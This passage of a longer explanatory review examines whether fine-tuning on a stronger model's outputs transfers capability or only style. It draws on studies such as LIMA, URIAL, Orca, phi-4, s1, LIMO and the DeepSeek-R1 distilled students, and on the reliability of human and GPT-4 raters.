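A small experiment with conversations gives the hypothesis better support. LIMA's training data contained only single questions and answers, and within three exchanges the model failed to follow the prompt in six of ten test conversations. After the group added 30 conversations and retrained the model, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the base model must have already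 learned nearly all of that.

### How this differs from the style-only view

Zhou and colleagues and the Berkeley group both attribute capability to pretraining, and both found that more data of the same kind did little for their models. But they interpreted high ratings differently. The Berkeley group checked its ratings against benchmark scores and concluded that style had misled its raters. Zhou and colleagues took similar ratings as evidence that LIMA was capable, but their main comparisons measured preferences, so they had no such check.

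The Berkeley group stressed the gap that remains after imitation. If Zhou and colleagues are right, a developer with a base model as good as ChatGPT's could close that gap with about a thousand good answers, and it would hardly matter who wrote them. No number of answers would be enough for a developer with a much weaker base model. In 2025, two projects, s1 and LIMO, applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning.

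LIMA's results show that a thousand examples can teach a strong base model to answer in a format people like. They don't rule out adding capability through fine-tuning, and a much larger set of examples, chosen to teach something the base model lacks, might do more.

### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by measuring what tuning changes in a model's output. They gave a prompt $q$ to a tuned model, which always chose its most probable next token, and recorded the answer $o_1, o_2, \dots$ Then they went through the answer one position at a time. At each position $t$ they gave the untuned base model the prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, and noted where the tuned model's next token came in the base model's own ranking:

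$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

A position counted as unshifted if the token was also the base model's first choice ($\eta_t = 1$), marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

One example is an answer about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58%, the beginning of "creators" 16% and "artists" 13%. The tuned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%. The position counts as marginal because the tuned model's first choice, "artists", was the base model's third.

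Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The group repeated the analysis on three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and found that between 5% and 8% of positions were shifted. One pair was Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, and a later version of Vicuna built on it, so the result also holds for an imitation model.

The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", along with tokens that begin a list or a refusal. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

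However, this test made the task much easier for the base model. At every position it was given the correct, well-organised answer that the tuned model had written so far, and it only had to predict the next token. Writing on its own, it might have gone wrong early and never reached the later positions. The count also weights every token equally. If 5% to 8% of tokens shift, a 200-token answer has 10 to 16 shifted tokens, and in a calculation a single changed digit can determine whether the answer is right.

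*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about chess. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. A small number of shifted tokens therefore does not prove that the change was simple. It also does not limit what fine-tuning could do, since it reflects only what these models gained from the data they were trained on.

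### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tried this with a method they called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights alone and puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. The questions ask what types of renewable energy exist, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers consist of a greeting, a numbered list and a short summary. The third is a polite refusal that suggests a better alternative.

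The group wrote these answers this way because they had noticed people liked the structure and tone of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's replies. URIAL is therefore also a form of imitation, with three examples in the prompt instead of thousands in the training data.

To test it, the group assembled 1,000 prompts from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to the other 200, which were harmful requests. The untuned Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 over the six scores with URIAL, and its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's own tuning. The smaller Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with URIAL, averaging 4.33 against 4.47. ChatGPT's own answers averaged 4.75. Human raters also compared answers to 100 prompts. URIAL won more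 often than it lost for both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, but more than 70% of the comparisons were ties.

The separate scores show where the improvement came from. In this table, ChatGPT is the teacher, and the "plain prompt" is the question given to the base model in a simple template without examples.

| Base model and score | Plain prompt | URIAL | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, factuality | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.83 | 60% |
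| Llama-2-7B, engagement | 3.09 | 4.65 | 4.58 | 105% |
| Llama-2-70B, factuality | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.83 | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B, engagement | 3.50 | 4.85 | 4.58 | 125% |

At both sizes, the prompt closed the whole gap in engagement but not in factuality. The larger base did much better on factuality, as the hypothesis predicts.

These scores have the same weakness as LIMA's. Lin and colleagues also prompted Llama-2-7B with examples whose answers were correct but plain. It averaged 3.18, more than a point below URIAL, and scored 3.56 for factuality, against URIAL's 4.16. Neither prompt gave the model any facts about the test questions. Perhaps the better-written examples led the model to write longer answers that made better use of what it had learned in pretraining, or perhaps GPT-4 gave confident, orderly answers more credit for accuracy. Either explanation would fit the scores.

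In one case fine-tuning seems to have done harm. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that the company had become Meta, while the fine-tuned Mistral answered that it had not. The group took this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge. In mathematics, coding and science, where a good tone helps least, they said that open models remained weak with or without URIAL. They added that mathematics and coding might still need fine-tuning.

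### How far prompting goes

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models, including the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let them use. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-question conversations designed by Vicuna's developers and scored out of ten by GPT-4.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
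|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version only on the first answer, and only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned versions' lead was larger for newer and stronger bases, which counts against their claim that tuning matters less when the base is strong. But developers may also have become better at tuning, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the base.

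GPT-4's base model with URIAL also scored lower on both answers than the tuned Llama-3-8B, though it is unlikely to contain less knowledge than such a small model. A low score on this test can mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability, so the test cannot show which abilities the base model lacks.

Base models have a reputation for rambling partly because of how people sample from them, and some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had the base model always choose its most probable token and penalised it for repeating itself. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers. Adding URIAL raised this only to 7.00, while the tuned version scored 8.06.

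Zhao and colleagues then tried longer prompts, using examples from a dataset that another team had built with help from a strong OpenAI model. First answers stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B did about as well when fine-tuned on them as when given them in the prompt. Beyond that, fine-tuning continued to improve it, and with 4,000 examples it came close to matching the official tuned version. Llama-3.1-8B needed fine-tuning on at least 2,000 examples to match its results with 20 or 30 in the prompt.

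The two methods differed most on answers to the second question in a conversation. All the examples were single questions and answers, and adding more of them to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved them. Including two-question conversations in the prompt partly fixed the problem, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers from 5.31 to 6.44. Still, only fine-tuning carried over to a situation its examples did not cover, so the two methods are not equivalent. But 4,000 examples is very little data, and the result fits the prediction that a strong base model needs little.

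### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of the training data to see how much of it a base model needs. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers without the questions, so the model could learn what good answers look like, but no answer was paired with a request. They then compared it with a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the full LIMA data, using a model as the judge and correcting for length. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. If the fully tuned model is scored at 50%, training on answers alone closed 86% of the gap between it and the base model.

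The training seems to work because the base model could already match answers to questions. Given a question, the base model assigned a higher probability to the real answer than to the answer to some other question 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned model. But the base model gave both answers such low probabilities that it would rarely have written either. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also finds that this kind of training produces models that follow instructions.

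Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining, so a base model may already be partly instruction-tuned. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any such data. Answers-only training gave nearly the same result, 43.7%.

Even good answers turned out not to be essential. The group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a single narrow task and gave it general questions:

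| Fine-tuning data | Wins against the fully tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles explained in ordinary prose how the American states got their names. Of the trained models, only the one trained on chess did no better than the base model, because it answered nearly every prompt with a chess game.

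Finally, the group skipped training and instead multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from three handwritten rules. One rule steadily raised the probability of ending the answer, another changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, such as "I" and "should", and the third penalised words that had already appeared. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the comparisons. This also partly answers the group's own objection about chess programs, since at least some of the change from base model to assistant is simple enough to write by hand.

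An imitator who trains a base model on ChatGPT's conversations and finds that it now answers questions has learned very little about ChatGPT, because training on a book of poems would have produced some of the same change. But the standard of comparison in these experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a thousand examples, which is far less capable than ChatGPT. The experiments explain how a base model becomes a basic assistant, but not what it would take to make it a good one.

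### What tuning does to the range of answers

If tuning only selects among answers the base model could already give, it should discard some of them. Earlier studies found that tuned models give less varied answers, which raises the question of whether useful content is lost. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the untuned Llama-2-7B with Meta's tuned version, drawing five answers from each model to every question. The questions had several reasonable answers, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark or how to manage one's time.

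The tuned model's five answers were more alike than the base model's, but each was much longer. On disputed yes-or-no questions, the tuned model's answers averaged 412 words and the base model's 37. The base model's answers usually took one side, which could change from one answer to the next, while the tuned model's more often presented both. When a base answer included something the tuned model had left out, GPT-4 usually judged the base answer unhelpful. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning removes poor answers and combines several good ones into one reply, without losing much of value.

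They then tried to reproduce the tuned model's answers by prompting the base model with examples and hints about what the answer should contain. The results resembled the tuned model's answers as closely as those answers resembled one another. The group took this as evidence that current tuning doesn't extend what a base model can do. The hints weaken that conclusion, because a prompt that includes part of an answer doesn't test whether the base model would have found that part alone. The first part of the study also left out coding and other tasks with a narrow range of correct solutions, where a base model is most likely to lack an ability.

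### Reasoning models

These studies examined ordinary assistants, whose answers are mostly explanation and advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the token-by-token comparison to a model that writes a long reasoning trace, a 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. At each token in the student's text, they checked whether much smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have chosen a different one.

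As with ordinary assistants, most of the differences looked like style. The common ones were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", mostly at the beginnings of sentences. But as the text went on, the share of positions where the models disagreed fell to about 20%, then rose again and stayed near 30%, whereas for an ordinary assistant and its base it fell and stayed low. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

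The comparison did not include the student's own base model, so the difference in size could explain some of the disagreement. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled in the same way agreed closely with the large model from start to finish.

The group's next experiment gives reason to doubt that such words are only style. The large model began each sentence, and a smaller model finished it once the two had agreed on several tokens in a row. On four tests of mathematics and science, this combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance while cutting computation by 30% to 50%. A word like "wait" can lead the model to recheck a step, which may change the final answer, even though the word itself carries no facts.

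## The case that better teacher data transfers capability

Other researchers accept that the ChatGPT copies of early 2023 learned little beyond style, but blame the training data. A ShareGPT conversation usually contains an answer without the reasoning behind it, and the Berkeley group's student models trained on at most 150 million tokens of such text. On this view, a student model can gain capability if the teacher writes out its reasoning, or if the student trains on far more of the teacher's text.

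### Explanations in place of answers

Less than two weeks after the Berkeley preprint, a Microsoft group replied with *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), a fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same base model as Vicuna's. They took prompts from FLAN V2, a collection of existing language tasks, and added one of 16 instructions to each, such as to think step by step and justify each step. ChatGPT answered five million of these prompts and GPT-4 answered one million, so Orca had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna. Orca trained on ChatGPT's answers first, then on GPT-4's. Without the ChatGPT stage, it scored about 4.5 points lower on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT.

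The group tested the models without solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT's. The Berkeley group had written that matching ChatGPT by imitation would take enormous datasets, more varied and of higher quality than any then available. Mukherjee and colleagues replied that such datasets were attainable. The two groups disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, since Microsoft could collect the six million answers used to train Orca, but most developers could not.

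Part of Orca's lead over Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard may come from testing the models without solved examples in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included such examples, LLaMA-13B scored about 40 with or without ShareGPT training, and ChatGPT also scored higher than it did without them. Vicuna's 23.3 may therefore partly reflect trouble answering without examples, which training on FLAN's short, exam-like tasks would fix. Orca and Vicuna were also trained on different prompts, amounts of data and kinds of answers, so comparing them cannot show how much GPT-4's explanations contributed.

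Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) refined the method in *Orca 2*, which used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They thought a small model should not always copy how a large one solves a problem, because GPT-4 may correctly answer in one line a question that a small model needs to work through. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on which strategy to use for each kind of task, such as reasoning step by step, recalling relevant facts first, or answering directly. They then replaced those instructions with a generic one in the training data, so the student saw only the task and the answer and had to learn which strategy suited which task. The group reported that the students matched or beat models five to ten times their size on reasoning tests.

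### Pretraining on a teacher's text

Another Microsoft team used the teacher's text in pretraining. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, on 6 billion tokens of selected web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval. A table in *Dr. Boot* (2025) compares this with 47% for GPT-3.5, 67% for GPT-4 and 14% for SantaCoder, a model of similar size trained on 236 billion tokens.

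Phi-1 outscores its teacher on HumanEval, which is striking, but it is a local imitator, meaning it imitates its teacher on a narrow set of tasks. The last stage of its training used coding exercises, and HumanEval also consists of coding exercises.

The phi models' abilities are hard to explain as elicitation. LIMA and Vicuna began with a base model already trained on a trillion tokens of other people's text, so their abilities could have come from that training. Phi-1 had no such base, although most of its data was still code from the web. Phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), is a clearer case. Its developers added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily activities and other general knowledge, and the only data not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of code. Its knowledge of daily life must therefore have come almost entirely from text written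 by a language model.

By the end of 2024 this approach had produced a much stronger model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model whose teacher was GPT-4o. They built 50 types of synthetic dataset with about 400 billion tokens in total, over 2,600 times the size of the Berkeley group's largest imitation set. They say that earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4's capabilities, whereas phi-4 "substantially surpasses" its teacher at answering science and mathematics questions. Their scores bear this out, but only for those subjects:

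| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4's results are nearly the reverse of what the Berkeley group found. The Berkeley student models matched ChatGPT's format but fell behind on problems, while phi-4 beats GPT-4o on hard problems but is far worse at following instructions exactly. Both studies found weak factual knowledge, with phi-4 answering almost no SimpleQA questions correctly.

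Phi-4 could overtake GPT-4o because its training data was better than GPT-4o's ordinary output. For many questions, its developers generated several answers and kept the most common one. A model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten will usually get it right in a vote over many attempts, so the winning answers are more reliable training data than single replies. The team also ran generated code against tests and had models criticise and revise their own drafts. Much of the raw material came from people, including licensed books, academic papers and tens of millions of questions with solutions. The team found questions written by people substantially more effective than synthetic ones. The improvement over GPT-4o therefore came partly from the filters and the human sources, rather than from imitation alone.

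Contamination is a serious worry with this kind of data, because the student's score will be too high if test questions, or rewritten versions of them, slip into the training set. The danger is greater when developers collect millions of exam-style questions from the web and ask a model to produce more like them. Abdin and colleagues strengthened their filters for phi-4. They also tested it on the American AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions of November 2024, which were held after they had collected all the training data. Phi-4 beat models of its own size and much larger ones, which is good evidence that its skill in mathematics is real. The AMC contains no science questions, so the evidence for GPQA is weaker and rests on its questions being original rather than taken from the web.

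Other developers have since adopted the method. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes an open collection of 191 billion synthetic tokens on science, technology and mathematics. When a student model answers a question wrongly, a teacher model identifies the likely misconception and writes an explanation to correct it. These explanations become training data.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The largest gains have come from training on reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and is trained to make the attempts that reach a correct answer more likely. R1 writes long traces in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller open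 models on them, without applying reinforcement learning to those models.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so R1 is not a proprietary teacher, and anyone can read its reasoning traces in full. Its students could therefore have had more information than an imitator gets through an API, but they learned only from R1's text, with the same fine-tuning method that the Berkeley group used.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
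|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, whose science questions need more knowledge. Larger students tended to score higher, but the choice of base model also mattered. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better at mathematics than the Llama model with more than twice as many.

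Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Marco-o1 v2* that small distilled models often repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they run out of space, and so never give an answer. They describe this as mechanically copying the teacher's reasoning patterns without taking in the logic. Such failures show that a student can learn the form of a trace without its substance, though one that learned only the form could not score 55.5 on AIME.

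### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for a student of the same size trained on R1's text. The student also led on GPQA Diamond, by 62.1 to 55.0, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, by 57.2 to 40.2. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models and takes less computing power, but that extending what the best models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

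Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, repeated the comparison with very little data. They gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on its responses. They did no filtering, so the data included the 15% or so of responses with a wrong answer. They then measured the student, its base and three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, all under the same conditions:

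| Test | Base | Best reinforcement-learning model | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |

AIME 2025 and HMMT, another competition for secondary-school students, took place after Qwen2.5 was released, so their questions could not have been in its pretraining data. The gain on AIME 2025 was 42 points, almost as large as the 44-point gain on AIME 2024, so memorised test questions cannot explain it.

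The student also wrote much longer answers, averaging almost 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, compared with about 1,100 for the base model. Some of the improvement must come from this extra length. But one of the reinforcement-learning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per problem and scored only 41.9, so what a model writes in those tokens also matters.

### A thousand traces from Gemini

The best-measured test with a proprietary teacher is *s1*, for which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and sent them to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Unlike OpenAI's reasoning models, Gemini returned its reasoning trace through the API. The group discarded questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then picked 1,000 examples from many subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct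 on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

The group measured base, student and teacher itself on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so it is possible to work out the share of the gap closed:

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base) | 26.7 | 8 | |
| s1 | 50.0 | 15 | 70% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 17 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | 18 | |

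Budget forcing makes the student work longer. When the student is about to end its trace, the software blocks the end token and adds the word "Wait", after which the student often rechecks its work. The group did not apply this to Gemini, so 70% is the fairer figure for what the student gained from its training data.

Even that figure is imprecise. The gap is ten problems, and if the base model had solved one more and the student one fewer, the share would have fallen to 56%. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that on so short a test, even averages over five runs of the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. The direction of the s1 result is still reliable, because Hu's group found even larger gains with R1's traces, averaged over many runs.

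Question selection made a large difference. The student scored 36.7 when trained on 1,000 of Gemini's traces picked at random, and 26.7, no better than its base model, when the 1,000 were picked only to cover many subjects. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to only 53.3, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000.

The traces did not need to be right, either. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final answers in the selected set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem, which a long attempt can demonstrate even if it ends in a mistake.

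### LIMO

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems, chosen from tens of millions because strong models often failed to solve them. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5 to 57.1. The solutions came from people, R1 and other open models, including the base model, so there is no single teacher against which to measure the student's gap. The researchers also tested the student on Chinese exams, although the training set contained no Chinese. Its score on problems from the 2024 Chinese high-school league rose from 27.3 to 75.4.

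The two groups' scores for this base model, 16.5 and 26.7, differ by about three AIME problems. Ye's group averaged the score over 16 attempts per problem, sampled with some randomness, while Muennighoff's group made one attempt, always choosing the most probable next token. Taking the base score from one paper and the student score from the other could change the apparent gain by ten points.

LIMO's other experiments are the strongest evidence that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, and its score fell to 6.5. With 114,000 examples that R1 had written, it reached 50.2. They also graded solutions to the same 500 problems by how well each solution explained and checked its steps. A student trained on the best-graded solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained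 on the worst. Harder problems also helped. With R1 writing all the solutions, replacing easy problems with old AIME questions raised the score by 16 points.

### A larger student of a proprietary model

Phi-4-reasoning was trained on far more of a proprietary model's reasoning than s1 was. Abdin and colleagues fine-tuned phi-4 on 1.4 million responses from OpenAI's o3-mini, totaling 8.3 billion distinct tokens. The responses included reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers. Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, presumably had access that other imitators lack.

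The team reports gains of more than 50 points on AIME 2025, a maths exam published after it had finalised its data. During training, the student began to use the format of a reasoning trace very early, but its accuracy kept rising for the rest of the run while its answers became slightly shorter. Style transferred first, as it had with ShareGPT data in 2023, but this time a large gain in capability followed.

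Most of the successes with reasoning traces are in competition mathematics, which is consistent with the Berkeley group's view that local imitation can work. Phi-4-reasoning is stronger evidence of broader transfer. It and a version with some additional reinforcement learning improved by 30 to 60 points on planning and puzzle tasks that the training data did not target, such as finding a meeting time that suits several calendars. The gains were smaller in biology and chemistry than in mathematics and physics.

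*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports the effect of distillation separately from that of later training for a smaller Phi model. Fine-tuning on distilled traces raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 10.0 to 43.3, and further training on preferred and rejected answers added under seven points.

### Transfer from the teacher or elicitation from the base

Although both s1 and LIMO used a stronger model's traces, their developers do not claim that these gave the student new abilities. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model was already exposed to large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". They compare this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues develop the idea into their own hypothesis that a few well-made demonstrations are enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge and enough room to work through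 the problem. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states Muennighoff and colleagues' suggestion more firmly, describing the s1 result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights".

Recent base models have seen a great deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues note that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 had 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. To test whether this exposure matters, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B, which matches the Qwen2.5 model in size and design but had weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0 on AIME, while the Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1.

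That experiment shows that the traces need a good base model, which we would expect whether they bring out ability the student already had or teach it a new method. A weaker base would have less ability to bring out, and also less of the algebra and geometry needed to learn the method. The small number of examples is better evidence for elicitation, as is the success of traces with wrong answers, since they can hardly have taught the student correct mathematics.

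The s1 group found that 59,000 traces were scarcely better than 1,000, but this is weak evidence for elicitation because the student had nearly caught up with Gemini by then and had little left to gain from it. R1 is a stronger teacher, so its students allow a fairer test of quantity. Hu's group and DeepSeek both trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's text, Hu's group with 920 examples and DeepSeek with about 800,000. If the gap runs from Hu's starting score of 16.8 to R1's 79.8, the small set closed about 70% of it and the large set 89%. These percentages are rough because the two groups ran their tests differently. They suggest that a model with this much mathematics in its pretraining gets most of the benefit from the first thousand traces, as elicitation predicts, and needs far more data to get the rest.

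The teacher's quality also matters, which is harder to explain if the student only needs a reminder of what it can already do. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 group later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, and the group describes the resulting model, s1.1, as better. For phi-4-reasoning, o3-mini was consistently a better teacher when Microsoft set it to a higher reasoning effort. A supporter of elicitation could reply that better demonstrations bring out more of what the student can already do.

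The comparisons with reinforcement learning also support this case. Reinforcement learning also starts from what the base model can do and improves on it, yet its results fell short of those from models trained on R1's outputs. However, neither reinforcement learning nor a single attempt at each problem perfectly measures the base model's hidden ability. When Hu's group gave the untuned base model eight attempts at each problem instead of one, it solved 46.9% of AIME 2024.

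On this evidence, the base model could already carry out most of the individual steps, and the traces probably trained it to string thousands of them together, check them and change course when one failed. A model that does this solves problems it otherwise would not, so it is more capable in the ordinary sense. Whether the improvement counts as new depends on whether the base model could have produced such a solution with a better prompt or more attempts.

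### Where scores stand in 2026

Open models now start from a much higher level than they did in these experiments. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 62.5 on AIME 2024 and 55.0 on AIME 2026 before any further training. With 4 billion parameters, it starts above the level that s1 reached with 32 billion, so a thousand traces of the kind used in early 2025 would add much less. Training this model with itself as the teacher raised its average over four competition tests from 48.5 to 50.0 at best. This hints that large gains need a teacher with something the student lacks, though the evidence comes from only one model that was already well trained.

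The strongest available teacher may still be a poor choice. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are unusually short. Strong models can make almost full use of these traces when given them in a prompt, but weak models can use them only partly.

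## Whether human raters and model judges can tell style from substance

The belief that early imitation models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT rested on ratings by people and GPT-4. These ratings are evidence of capability only if the rater can tell a correct answer from a well-presented one. Several groups have tested this by changing an answer's style or its facts and checking which change affects the rating more.

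### The Berkeley crowd study

Gudibande and colleagues recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them 255 prompts held back from training. For each prompt, a worker saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and either picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The 71 workers lived in English-speaking countries, had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had approval ratings of 95% or more. They earned about $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000.

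The best student's score of about 70% counts both wins and ties against ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often the workers preferred the student. A student that won 35% of comparisons and tied 35% would score 70%, as would one that won 10% and tied 60%. A worker who can't tell which of two answers is right may reasonably call them equal, and every such tie raises the student's score.

The ratings levelled off quickly as the group added imitation data. With only 255 prompts, chance can move a figure like 70% by about six points either way, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Ratings did rise with the size of the base model, which suggests that the workers noticed some differences in capability, but a larger base model may also copy ChatGPT's style better.

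The group also removed prompts that closely resembled a training example, so that students could not score well by repeating memorised answers. It removed non-English and coding prompts because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers. Leaving out code probably helped the students, which were far behind ChatGPT on HumanEval, but it can't explain most of their success. If coding had made up 16% of the test, as it did of the ShareGPT sample, and the student had lost all those comparisons, its score would have fallen from 70% to 59%.

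The prompts that remained are a bigger problem, because someone who can't check a program probably can't check an explanation of actor-critic methods either. The study did not separately measure whether the workers' judgments were correct.

GPT-4 also compared answers to the same prompts. Like the crowd workers' ratings, its ratings stayed roughly flat as imitation data increased and rose with the size of the base model, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did. The researchers thought GPT-4 might be a cheap substitute for crowd workers on some tasks, but also that it might share their biases. If it does, its agreement with them is only weak evidence that the ratings are right.

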